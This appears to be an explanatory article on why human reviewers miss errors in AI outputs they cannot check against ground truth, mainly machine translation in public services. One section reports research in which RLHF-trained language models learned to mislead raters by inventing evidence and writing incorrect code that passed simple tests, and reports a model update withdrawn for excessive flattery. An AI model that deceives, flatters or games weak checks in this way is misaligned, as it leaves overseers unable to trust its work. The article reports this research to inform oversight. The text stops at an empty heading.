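# Automation complacency in human review of AI outputs that cannot be checked against ground truth

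## What does it mean to review an AI output without being able to check it?

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. Much of the early research on it concerned aircraft cockpits, where automation had changed the pilot's job from flying the plane to monitoring it. Investigators listed poor monitoring among the causes of several major incidents. The same division of labour is now common in offices, hospitals and courts, where an AI system produces a translation, a summary or a risk score and a member of staff looks it over before anyone acts on it.

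Reviewing an AI output catches errors only if the reviewer has something to compare it with. Ground truth is the correct answer against which someone could score the output, and the source is the text, recording or case file the AI worked from. A bilingual editor who has an English letter and its Spanish translation can use the source, the English letter, to work out the ground truth sentence by sentence. A clerk who has the same two documents but reads no Spanish can still approve the translation without being able to check it.

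### How the correct answer goes missing

The clerk lacks the skill to check the output. *Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) tested this situation in an experiment. People who spoke English but little or no Spanish saw COVID-19 guidance in English next to a machine's Spanish version, and had to decide whether the Spanish was safe to pass to a hypothetical neighbour or needed a bilingual person's review first. Such situations are common in practice. *Uses of AI Translation in Public Services* (Vieira, 2024) surveyed 2,520 UK professionals in health and social care, legal and emergency services and the police, and found that 33% had used machine translation at work. It warns that errors may be hard to identify for anyone who does not speak both languages. The users did not seem much troubled by this. *Automatic translation in public services* (İlkılıç, Koponen and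 Nurminen, 2026) cites figures from the UK survey showing that 78.3% of respondents had used machine translation to communicate with the public, and 89.6% were at least somewhat confident that they could cross language barriers with it.

In *Reaching multilingual communities*, Orrego-Carmona, Ghosh and Valdez (2026) questioned 45 staff of charities, community groups and councils in the English West Midlands and found that policies on using machine translation were rare. Of the 41 who answered whether their organisation used it, 24 said it did. Six respondents from charities reported using unedited machine translation for the legal content on their websites.

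A reviewer who doesn't know the language of a translation can still check it for some errors. The City of Philadelphia's *Translation Quality Handbook* tells staff to look for garbled text, missing characters and type too small to read, to test the links, and to make sure phone numbers are up to date. As a bonus, it suggests asking a multilingual colleague, which is the only one of these checks that tests the meaning. A letter that turns "you may appeal" into "you may not appeal" would pass all the others. İlkılıç and colleagues faced a small version of this problem in their own survey. One of the three authors speaks no Finnish or Swedish, so they machine-translated the written answers, and a co-author who knows all the languages involved reviewed and corrected the results.

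A person reviewing a summary usually has the skill to check it but lacks the source or the time to read it. A manager who receives an AI summary of a meeting she missed cannot tell what it left out. A caseworker may have the 300-page file one click away, but reading it would take the hours the tool is meant to save. This problem is easier to fix than a reviewer not knowing a language, because an organisation can provide access to the source and pay for the time to read it, and the reviewer can compare a few passages. Even then, omissions are harder to catch than invented claims, which the reviewer can look up, because nothing in the summary points to what is missing.

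A risk score is a forecast, so it can be checked against ground truth only later, if at all. Hospitals, for example, eventually know which patients had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers could therefore establish that the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used warning system, had failed to identify 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital patients (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*).

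In other settings, the decision itself can prevent anyone from learning whether the AI output was right. Many American judges consult risk scores when deciding whom to release before trial. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) explains that the data show whether a defendant failed to appear in court only if a judge released that defendant. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because a human choice determines which cases have a known outcome. A judge who detains a harmless person because of a wrong score gets no sign of the mistake.

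Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 patients after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them (57%), nobody will ever know whether they would have recovered with continued treatment, because doctors withdrew or limited life support or because something else, such as organ failure, intervened. Three to five clinical experts per patient estimated the chance of recovery had treatment continued, and the researchers treated these estimates as beliefs, not outcomes. Prediction models that ranked the patients with known outcomes about equally well could still give quite different probabilities for the patients with unknown outcomes, so a model's good performance on the first group may not carry over to the second.

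People who can check an output can also disagree about whether it is acceptable. When Ki and colleagues asked five bilingual annotators to judge which of 40 translations were safe to share, the annotators agreed only moderately (0.449 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The researchers selected 20 examples with high agreement for the experiment. One way to reduce disagreement is to ignore style and ask only about serious errors, meaning those that could change what a reader does or what happens to a person. Futurism relays an example from Ariel Koren, founder of an emergency interpreter network. A woman seeking asylum from her abusive father had called him "mi jefe", which is colloquial Spanish for a father. The translation app rendered it literally as her "boss", which an official reading only the English would have no reason to question, and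 by Koren's account the authorities turned her application down.

### Complacency, bias and reliance

Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, find that most definitions of complacency share three elements: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some norm requires, and performs worse as a result. Researchers dispute the third element. Some infer complacency only from a missed error, which Merritt and colleagues consider somewhat circular. Others compare how often the person checked with how often an ideal monitor would have checked.

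Comparing the reviewer with an ideal monitor seems the better approach, since a careless reviewer can be lucky and a careful one can miss things. But the comparison is hard to apply to the clerk, who reads no Spanish. An ideal monitor in a cockpit looks at the gauges every so often, but it is unclear how often the clerk should reread the Spanish. Once the clerk has tested the links and compared the phone numbers, rereading adds very little, and a clerk who stops there is unable to check more rather than unwilling. Both failings can lead to the same missed error, but they need different remedies, because urging diligence helps only a reviewer who still has something to check.

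Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice over other evidence. *Automation*, a report for NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, divides the resulting errors into commission errors, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system failed to flag it. In one of the report's experiments, 80 students worked through a simulated flight task with 100 events to respond to, such as a gauge drifting into its red zone. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced the events. The aid did not announce six of them, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of the six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On another six events, the aid gave an instruction that conflicted with the other instruments, and students followed the aid an average of 3.92 times out of six.

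All the students with the aid remembered afterwards that their gauges were accurate, and nearly all remembered that the aid was not fully reliable. They knew they had the ground truth in front of them and often did not use it. The aid still helped overall, as students with it handled 88.67 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 83.68 for students without it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports a similar mix of benefit and harm in a task closer to office work. Participants missed prescribing errors when the software raised no alert and acted on alerts that were clinically wrong, but correct alerts greatly reduced the number of errors. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, argue that complacency and automation bias overlap and that both depend heavily on where people direct their attention.

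Researchers studying AI advice tend to use the term "reliance" instead. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting a wrong output and under-reliance as rejecting a right one. Appropriate reliance requires people to tell right outputs from wrong ones and act accordingly, so someone who accepts everything from an accurate system gets good results but is complying rather than relying on it appropriately. Reliance is a behaviour, unlike trust, which is an attitude. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) adds that over-reliance is typically unintentional, and that organisations can foster it by treating a system as authoritative.

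Signal detection theory provides a way to measure a reviewer's performance. Psychologists have long applied it to tasks such as spotting a blip on a radar screen, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who watch for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs flagged. Neither means much alone, since a reviewer who flags everything has a hit rate of 100%. Calculating either rate requires knowing which outputs were wrong.

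### An office that cannot read its own letters

Suppose an office sends out 1,000 machine-translated letters a week in a language none of its staff can read, and 20 of them contain a serious error. A reviewer looks at every letter and flags 58.

| | Reviewer flags | Reviewer approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters with a serious error | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Sound letters | 50 | 930 | 980 |
| All letters | 58 | 942 | 1,000 |

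The reviewer catches 8 of the 20 wrong letters, a hit rate of 40%, and flags 50 of the 980 correct ones, a false alarm rate of about 5.1%. Of the 942 letters that go out, 12 are wrong, or 1.3%, compared with 2% without review. The improvement is modest, but it reflects some discernment, because pulling 58 letters at random would have caught only about one of the wrong ones.

The office's records contain only the bottom row of the table, which gives an approval rate of 94.2%. The person who picks 58 letters at random produces the same row as a reviewer who catches all 20 errors or one who catches none. Depending on the reviewer, the share of bad letters among those approved could be anywhere from zero to 2.1%. The office cannot calculate that range because it does not know that 20 of the letters are bad.

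If someone who approves everything replaced the reviewer, all 20 bad letters would go out. Yet the office's records would look smoother, with a 100% approval rate and no letters waiting for a second opinion. Even a manager who somehow knew which letters were bad could draw the wrong conclusion by counting correct decisions, because the person who approves everything makes 980 correct decisions out of 1,000, compared with only 938 for the reviewer who catches eight serious errors.

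Paying a translator to read the 58 flagged letters would help a little. The office would learn that 8 of the flags were justified, but it would learn nothing about the 942 letters it had already posted, which contain the other 12 errors. The court is in a similar position, because it sees what released defendants do but never what detained ones would have done. To estimate how many errors the reviewer missed, the office would have to check some of the letters the reviewer approved.

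Recipients can sometimes get errors corrected by complaining. When Minnesota's Department of Human Services posted a faulty Hmong text on Facebook, a reader contacted the department and then raised the matter in public, and the department replaced the text with a note acknowledging "significant errors", as Sahan Journal reported. The department said that it does not use machine translation and that the text came from an outside contractor, according to MPR News' *State agency messaging in Hmong gets lost in translation* (2024), so an office can be just as unable to spot a human translator's mistakes. But any Hmong speaker could object to that text because it was public, whereas a letter typically has one reader, who may never see the English original and may not know that anything is wrong.

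The EDPS (2025), the European Union's data protection supervisor, calls human oversight meaningful when a person's active involvement improves the quality of the decisions rather than being a procedural formality. The reviewer in the example meets that standard by a margin of eight letters a week, and the person who approves everything does not. But the office cannot tell from its files which of the two is doing the better job.

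## Why do people check automated output less than they should?

People check an automated system less when it performs steadily and they have other work to do. *Performance consequences of automation-induced complacency* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that this harms performance. Volunteers spent four 30-minute sessions on a simplified flight simulation, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. The routine sometimes missed a malfunction, which the volunteers then had to notice and correct themselves.

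For some volunteers, the automated routine handled a constant share of malfunctions, either 87.5% or 56.25%. For others, its reliability alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. Volunteers with the alternating routine detected about 82% of its failures, compared with only about 33% for those with the constant routine. The gap appeared after roughly 20 minutes. In a second experiment, volunteers only had to watch the gauges, and they detected failures efficiently whether or not the reliability varied.

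An office's translation tool meets both conditions for poor monitoring because its reliability changes little from week to week and the clerk has other work waiting. But the volunteers' detection rates don't apply to the clerk, because the routine failed on at least one malfunction in eight, far more often than a tool that gets 2% of letters wrong, and the volunteers, unlike the clerk, could check it against their gauges.

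### Where attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey turned findings like these into a step-by-step model in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. It starts with a person's readiness to leave a system unchecked, which depends on how reliable and consistent the system is, the person's attitudes to technology, how tired they are, and how much else they have to do. When other tasks compete for attention, this readiness leads the person to stop looking at the information that would reveal an error, or to look at it without taking it in. This does no harm until the automation is wrong, when the person misses a problem or acts on bad advice. Noticing a failure lowers the person's readiness to leave the system unchecked, while a long run without noticed failures raises it.

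Studies have found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not overcome it. Automation bias affected teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. If a clerk misses an error, adding a second clerk or reminding the first to be careful is therefore unlikely to help much.

In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (2021), the psychologist Christopher Wickens uses a simple formula for where people look. The chance that someone looks at a display rises with how much it stands out, how likely they think it is to show something new, and how much the task it serves matters. The chance falls with the effort of getting to it. A caseworker who has an AI summary on the screen and the 300-page file one click away expects to find nothing wrong and faces hours of reading, so they will open the file only if the case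 is important enough to outweigh both.

The lumberjacks in the title refer to the idea that the more automation helps when it works, the worse people do when it fails, just as a taller tree falls harder. In one experiment, people steered a simulated robotic arm by hand, steered it along a guidance line, or let an autopilot follow the line. The automation worked perfectly through hours of practice and six trials, but on the seventh it used wrong coordinates and the line led into a table. The autopilot had improved routine performance the most, but it led to the worst results when the line was wrong. The guidance line alone helped less but did little harm when it failed. A tool that drafts an entire letter is closer to the autopilot, because the clerk no longer does any of the work that might have revealed the mistake.

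### Rare errors

Errors are also harder to catch when they are rare. Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with visual search, the task of finding a target among other items, such as a weapon in an X-rayed bag. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which miss rates rose from 10% to 30–40% when researchers changed only how often a target appeared.

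Even specialists miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe put the same breast scans into specialists' ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and into a test set where it was common. The specialists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the test, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. People miss extremely rare targets even more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

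This can cancel much of the benefit of a better tool. For example, if an upgrade cut serious errors from 100 per 1,000 letters to 20, but the share that the reviewer missed rose from 10% to 35%, the number of errors that got through would fall only from ten to seven. Nobody has shown that reviewers of letters follow this pattern, and a mistranslated sentence is a different kind of target from a knife in a bag. Still, an office that upgrades its translator shouldn't assume that its reviewer will keep catching the same share of errors.

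Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes three possible mechanisms: people may give up searching sooner, demand more evidence before calling something a target, or be less likely to look at items that resemble one. Forcing people to wait before answering did not eliminate the problem, and neither filming them nor showing them which parts of the display they had not yet looked at reduced it.

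Other experiments point to haste and inattention. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports that people answer faster when targets are rare, and that researchers could readily reduce the misses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention. A chance to go back could help a reviewer who clicks "approve" too quickly, but not one who read the output attentively and saw no problem.

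### Reluctant to flag, or unable to tell?

Signal detection theory separates two reasons why a reviewer's hit rate might fall. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from sound ones. The criterion, written c, measures how much evidence of a problem the reviewer needs before flagging an output. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formulas for people who check AI-assisted work:

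d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 2.3% becomes about −2. A d′ of zero means the reviewer is guessing, and a higher c means the reviewer is more reluctant to flag.

The reviewer of the 1,000 machine-translated letters caught 8 of the 20 serious errors and flagged 50 of the 980 sound letters, which gives a d′ of 1.38 and a c of 0.94. The table shows two ways the number of errors caught could fall from 8 to 4.

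| | d′ | c | Serious errors caught | Sound letters flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviewer | 1.38 | 0.94 | 8 of 20 | 50 of 980 |
| More reluctant to flag | 1.38 | 1.53 | 4 of 20 | 13 of 980 |
| Less able to tell | 0.21 | 0.94 | 4 of 20 | 145 of 980 |

The reluctant reviewer can still recognize a suspicious letter, and would catch more errors if the office encouraged flagging. The reviewer who is less able to recognize one does barely better than chance, since pulling 149 letters at random would catch about three of the errors. Encouraging that reviewer to flag more would mostly add to the translator's bill, but better evidence would help. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes between an overseer having access to the cues that point to a problem and being able to notice them. For example, a clerk who reads no Spanish has the whole translation on the screen but cannot use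 most of the cues in it.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that an overseer's accuracy can change because they have become better at telling sound work from flawed work or because they have become more suspicious. An overall accuracy score can hide which of these happened. Similarly, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that common measures, such as how often people agree with an AI, don't reveal whether a tool's design has changed how much evidence people demand. It finds that people using tools that help them weigh hypotheses demand about as much evidence as they would without AI.

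In visual search, making targets rarer mainly shifts people's criterion, which is how much evidence they need before they report a target. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people were much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare (a very large standardised difference of 1.80). The difference in sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, was small (0.13) and not statistically significant. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts in criterion, so selective publication may have inflated the 1.80.

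The same meta-analysis found a larger shift when experimenters told people after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find, which seems to teach people to expect nothing. Caruso and colleagues conclude that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the effect for jobs where feedback is scarce. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people became more willing to report the rare category. A clerk who gets no feedback on past letters might therefore be less affected than an airport screener in a laboratory, unless the clerk takes the silence to mean that everything was fine.

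### How unseen errors breed carelessness

There is good reason to think people take the absence of visible errors as a sign that they don't need to check. Psychologists call this "learned carelessness". Someone skips a precaution, suffers no harm and concludes that the precaution was unnecessary. Each time this happens, it becomes easier to skip the precaution again. In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, this loop makes a person more willing to leave a system unchecked.

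A railway incident shows how quickly complacency can develop. In May 2015, a team working on the track near Doncaster in England walked back from their work site while trains were running. They came to no harm, but this showed only that no train had happened to hit them. After lunch they again walked without having the line blocked, and had a near miss. All of them agreed that complacency was a factor, according to Aerossurance's *Complacency*, which reports on the investigation by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch.

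The track workers found out that they had been wrong, but the clerk rarely does. Approving a letter shortens the queue immediately, while a serious error harms someone the clerk will never meet. Twelve bad letters go out every week. If one in a hundred leads to a complaint, the office hears of a problem about once every eight weeks, and it posts more than 7,500 letters in that time. A clerk who judged by complaints would estimate the error rate at roughly one in 8,000, when it is about one in 80.

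Complaints are so rare that the clerk would get much the same feedback whether the tool was excellent or mediocre, and a careless reviewer would simply finish earlier than a careful one.

### When is it rational not to check?

Moray and Inagaki objected in 2000 to treating infrequent checking as a personal failing, since the fault may lie in poor system design. "To claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator," they wrote, as quoted by Aerossurance. Checking takes time that a person could spend on something else, so even an ideal monitor does not check everything and will miss some failures.

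A simple calculation shows when checking is worthwhile. A check pays for itself when

chance of an error × chance that the check detects it × loss from an undetected error > cost of the check.

In the office, 2% of letters contain a serious error, and the reviewer catches 40% of those letters. If a check costs £2 of staff time, the loss from a bad letter must exceed £250 for checking to save more than it costs, because 0.02 × 0.4 × £250 = £2. If the reviewer catches only 10%, the loss must exceed £1,000.

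Following up on flags also costs money. If a translator charges £20 to look at each of the 58 flagged letters, the office spends £2,000 on checking and £1,160 on second opinions to stop eight errors. This raises the break-even point from £250 to £395 per error.

A missed appeal deadline can easily cost someone more than £1,000, so the office may well want the letters checked even by a reviewer who catches only 10% of errors. But checking takes the clerk's time and adds to their backlog, while the recipient bears most of the loss from a missed error. Skimming can therefore make sense for the clerk but be bad for the office and the people it writes to. When the loss falls between the two thresholds, at £600 for example, a check is worth making if the reviewer catches 40% of errors but not if they catch 10%. Telling the clerk to try harder makes the check more worthwhile only if the extra effort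 catches more errors. Giving the clerk something to compare the translation with could help them do that.

The criterion, or threshold for flagging, involves a similar trade-off, between missed errors and needless flags. When 98% of letters are sound, the threshold should be higher than if half were wrong, because most suspicions turn out to be groundless. By the formula in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, if a missed error and a needless flag matter equally, a reviewer should flag a letter only when the evidence favours "wrong" over "sound" by at least 49 to 1 (980 to 20). The more a missed error matters, the lower the threshold should be. The original reviewer in the table flags letters at odds of about 3.7 to 1, which is right if a missed error matters about 13 times as much as a needless flag. The reluctant reviewer's threshold is right if it matters about six times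 as much. If a needless flag costs £20 and a bad letter makes someone lose their benefits, both reviewers flag too few letters.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion with a model of how people take advice. In the model, a general leaning towards accepting an AI's advice improves the combined result when the AI is more accurate than the person, but can worsen it when the person is more accurate. A clerk who knows no Spanish is much less accurate than the translator, so approving most letters is a reasonable default. However, the model scores answers only as right or wrong, so it ignores that a translation that reverses someone's right to appeal does more harm than one with a clumsy greeting.

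*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates how often an ideal monitor would look at the automated task in a flight simulation. The best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. In data from an earlier experiment, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than this ideal, but they improved over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them worse.

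Approving output without checking it can still be irrational. The calculation depends on an error rate and a hit rate, and the clerk who relies on complaints gets the error rate wrong by a factor of about a hundred. But the office is more to blame than the clerk, because only the office can pay someone to measure the real rates.

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) object to the concept of automation-induced complacency itself. In *Human factors and folk models*, they use it as their main example of a "folk model", an everyday notion that passes for a scientific explanation. They argue that such models substitute one label for another instead of breaking a problem into measurable parts, that no evidence can prove them false, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant to cover. They would rather study what people do than infer an uncertain state of mind. Other researchers have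 defended related concepts that drew the same criticism, such as trust in automation, by citing a large body of experiments and behavioural, physiological and questionnaire measures.

The objection is strongest when investigators use the word "complacency" to explain something that has gone wrong. British rail investigators reviewed accidents and incidents to track workers since 2005 and found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75% of them, more than any other factor. A factor that common does little to explain why one team had an accident and another did not. Someone investigating a bad letter would learn more by asking what the clerk could have compared it with, how many minutes each letter got, and what happened the last time someone flagged one.

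*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) returns to a point that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made in 1983. Organisations automate a task because a machine does it more reliably or cheaply than a person, and then ask a person to make sure the machine is working. Bainbridge added that the monitor must be skilled enough to know what to look for. Both problems arise when an office buys translation software because none of its staff speak Spanish, and then asks the same staff to review the Spanish.

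### When training rewards approval

Developers can also unintentionally make wrong outputs harder to spot when they use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. If the raters cannot fully check the answers, the training rewards any that look right to them, even wrong ones.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about long passages, or its solutions to programming problems. After the model was trained with RLHF, people approved its answers more often, but the answers were no more accurate. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading task and 18.3% on the programming task. The trained models would, for example, select or invent supporting evidence, or write incorrect programs that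 passed simple tests. The experiment used small, now obsolete models, so its percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

Later evidence suggests that newer models have the same underlying problem. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. The company said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, and that this had probably weakened the part of the signal that kept flattery in check. Early users had liked the new version, but some expert testers had felt it was slightly off. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Liang and colleagues found that training on human feedback made language models markedly more likely to make statements with no regard for the truth, including some that were technically correct but misleading.

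Persuasive output does not always make reviewers less vigilant. *Beyond Accuracy* considers how an elaborate record of the steps behind a recommendation might affect an overseer. The record could lower sensitivity by making flawed work harder to tell from sound work, or it could shift the criterion by making the overseer more or less suspicious of everything. Wen and colleagues' result looks more like lost sensitivity, since people accepted more wrong answers even though they were trying to judge correctness. Fluent translations may mislead reviewers in a similar way.

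This gives the office a reason to be careful with its own records. If it sent its 942 weekly approvals back to the developer as examples of good translations, 12 of them would contain serious errors that its reviewer had missed.

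## How well do people judge translations from or into a language they cannot read?

The quality of a translation depends on its fluency, which is how naturally it reads, and its adequacy, which is how much of the source's meaning it keeps. Popović (2020), in *Relations between comprehensibility and adequacy errors in machine translation output*, gives the example of a film review that praised the special effects "with the mummy's ghost", which the machine translation turned into the mother's ghost. The translated sentence was fluent, and nothing in it would make a reader suspect that the film had a mummy. A translation can also have the opposite problem. "All these experiment was carry out this year" is bad English, but it is easy to understand.

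A reader can judge fluency from the translation alone, but judging adequacy (whether the translation preserves the meaning) requires the source or a correct translation. Poor fluency is therefore a useful warning sign only if clumsy translations also tend to be wrong, as was the case with older systems. In *Fluency Over Adequacy*, Martindale and Carpuat (2018) examined machine translations from a 2016 research competition. Only 434 of 43,911 segments (about 1%) were fluent but misleading, and segments that read badly generally had the meaning wrong too.

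Neural systems, which became common at about that time, produce more natural text than earlier systems. Martindale and Carpuat warned that this text is sometimes fluent but unrelated to the source, and Popović cites later research showing that neural systems produce more misleading translations than their predecessors did. Savoldi, Ramponi and colleagues (2025), in *Translation in the Hands of Many*, add that large language models make the problem worse because their output sounds confident even when it is wrong. Fluent wording is now weak evidence that a translation is accurate, although clumsy wording still suggests a problem.

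### Wrong translations that make sense

Popović measured how often readers fail to notice that a translation is wrong. Three online systems translated 222 English film and product reviews into Croatian or Serbian. Native speakers of those languages who also knew English read only the translations at first and marked whatever they could not understand. About two weeks later, they compared the translations with the English and marked whatever had changed in meaning. Of the words with a seriously wrong meaning, 30% had caused the readers no difficulty, 25% had seemed only slightly off, and 45% had been incomprehensible.

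If a word counts as flagged when the reader could not understand it, Popović's readers had a hit rate of 45% and a false alarm rate of about 6%. The imaginary reviewer of the office's 1,000 letters has similar rates, 40% and 5%, but Popović's readers knew the language of the translation. The translations also date from January 2020, and today's smoother ones probably give readers fewer clues. Some of the false alarms would still have been useful, because about a third of the correct words that readers could not understand were confusing only because of errors nearby.

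Omissions were much harder to notice. Without the source, the readers spotted only about one in nine, and when they suspected an omission, they were wrong two times out of three. If a translator drops the sentence giving the deadline for an appeal, the letter will probably still seem complete and sensible to the recipient.

### The museum experiment

Popović's readers were looking for problems and knew both languages. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 452 visitors to Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, D.C. The visitors had to help a fictional Spanish speaker find a lost item by retracing her steps through the museum. In each of four trials, they saw a message from her in Spanish with an English translation. They said whether the translation seemed correct, unclear or problematic, chose which of two photos matched the message, and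 rated their confidence. They then learned whether they had chosen the right photo.

The first and last translations were correct and the two in between were wrong. The researchers randomly assigned each visitor to see one of three types of error:

- A fluency error that did not affect the choice of photo. For example, a message about looking at a stringed instrument became "Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase."
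- An adequacy error that did not affect the choice, because the altered meaning still pointed to the right photo.
- An adequacy error that pointed to the wrong photo. In one message, the woman said she had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, but the translation was "Write letters and signs of many languages." The right photo showed a floor covered in characters, and the wrong one showed a wall of handwritten sticky notes.

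The results depended on how much Spanish the visitors said they knew.

| Knowledge of Spanish | Visitors | Noticed fluency errors | Noticed adequacy errors | Chose worse when the translation pointed to the wrong photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | No | No | Yes |
| Some | 353 | Yes | No | Yes |
| High | 36 | Yes | Yes | No |

"No" in the middle columns means that visitors did not rate the wrong translations significantly lower than the correct ones. Only about 21 visitors without Spanish saw each type of error, so the experiment could have missed a modest ability to notice them. The result for visitors with some Spanish is more reliable because there were 353 of them. They noticed awkward English but not a changed meaning, so an office that asks a colleague with school Spanish to check a letter may miss the same kind of error.

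Oddly, visitors who did not know Spanish did not notice even the fluency errors. English speakers who saw only the English had been able to spot these errors when the researchers prepared the materials. Perhaps the Spanish text next to the translation made visitors assume that a strange phrase reflected something in the original.

Visitors who knew less Spanish were less confident in their choices, but confidence did not fall significantly at any level of Spanish when the translation was wrong. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people who knew no Spanish relied on the translations because they had no strategy for evaluating them, rather than because they were sure the translations were right. Visitors who saw misleading translations were more likely to report comparing the English with the Spanish, but this did not help people who knew little Spanish.

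The task's design may explain some of the reliance. Visitors had to pick a photo and, unlike the clerk, could not ask for a second opinion. The stakes were also low, although Xiao and colleagues suspect that people who volunteer for a study in a museum examine translations more closely than most users do.

### Which errors damage trust?

Martindale and Carpuat showed 89 people in the United States five machine-translated news passages, and asked how much they trusted each translation and the system, both before and after they saw a human translation. The fourth passage was good for one group, clumsy for another, and fluent but misleading for the third. Trust fell sharply after the clumsy translation and much less after the misleading one, even though the human translation had revealed the mistake. The researchers had expected the misleading translation to reduce trust the most. The comparison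 relies on one passage per group, so something particular to those passages may have influenced the result.

Misleading translations lowered museum visitors' willingness to use the translator again about as much as clumsy ones did. On a five-point scale, willingness averaged 2.90 after adequacy errors that pointed to the wrong photo, 2.81 after fluency errors and 3.00 after harmless adequacy errors. These differences are small, but they suggest why the two studies disagree. Misleading translations led museum visitors to wrong answers, whereas believing one had no consequences for Martindale and Carpuat's participants.

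### Explaining errors away

Even when people notice something strange in a translation, they often find a reason to accept it. In *Fatal flaws?*, Qiu and Pym (2024) showed 16 English speakers a clip from a Chinese historical drama with uncorrected machine-translated subtitles. Nine knew no Chinese, and the researchers did not tell any of them that the subtitles were machine-translated. In one scene, a customer at a market stall asks the price of an item, and the subtitles give it in "words" because the system misread the name of a coin. Three of the viewers who knew no Chinese first suspected a mistake, but then decided that the seller wanted to be paid in conversation.

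Another subtitle said a character had no hands, when the Chinese idiom meant that he was physically weak. One viewer rewound the clip to look for a man without hands. In a test afterwards, six of the 16 chose the missing hands as the reason another character was excited to meet him. One student of Chinese heard the correct name of the capital city in the dialogue but trusted the different name in the subtitles. Ten viewers pointed out at least one translation error, but only three of them said the errors had reduced their trust.

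Viewers of a drama set in ancient China expect unfamiliar customs and lose little if they misunderstand one. A newcomer reading a letter from a benefits office has more to lose, but may find official procedures just as unfamiliar and so be just as willing to believe that a strange instruction is real.

### Misunderstandings in conversation

In a conversation, people can ask what a strange message means. In *Understanding and Being Understood*, Robertson and Díaz (2022) studied 19 text chats in which one person wrote in English, the other wrote in Spanish, Farsi, Igbo or Tagalog, and Google Translate translated the messages. The participants played roles such as a tenant and a landlord discussing repairs. Each saw only their own messages and the translations of the other person's. When the participants reviewed the chats afterwards, 236 of the 628 messages had caused a misunderstanding or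 needed correcting.

Participants judged a translation by whether it read well and whether the conversation flowed. In one chat, a parent told a prospective nanny that a child had a cashew allergy, and asked whether the nanny had experience with allergies and EpiPen training. The nanny, reading in Igbo, thought the message said the child was stubborn and replied that he could handle them. The parent took this as reassurance about the allergy and moved on. The nanny said afterwards he had understood everything, and discovered the mistake only when he saw the transcript.

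When participants did find a message confusing, they usually ignored the confusing part. Robertson and Díaz counted 60 messages where recipients did this, 21 where they guessed, and 20 where they asked for clarification. These counts are rough because they depend partly on what people remembered to mention in interviews. Ignoring or guessing could make the misunderstanding worse, because senders took any plausible reply as a sign that they had been understood.

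Participants also blamed each other for the system's mistakes. One tenant asked politely when someone could fix the ceiling, but the system translated this as an order to "hurry up". The landlord was surprised at the tenant's tone and did not suspect a translation error. A caseworker who reads a translated letter could likewise blame the applicant for the system's mistake.

If so few people ask for clarification when they only have to type a line, even fewer will probably phone an office about a confusing letter.

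### Reading only one of the two languages

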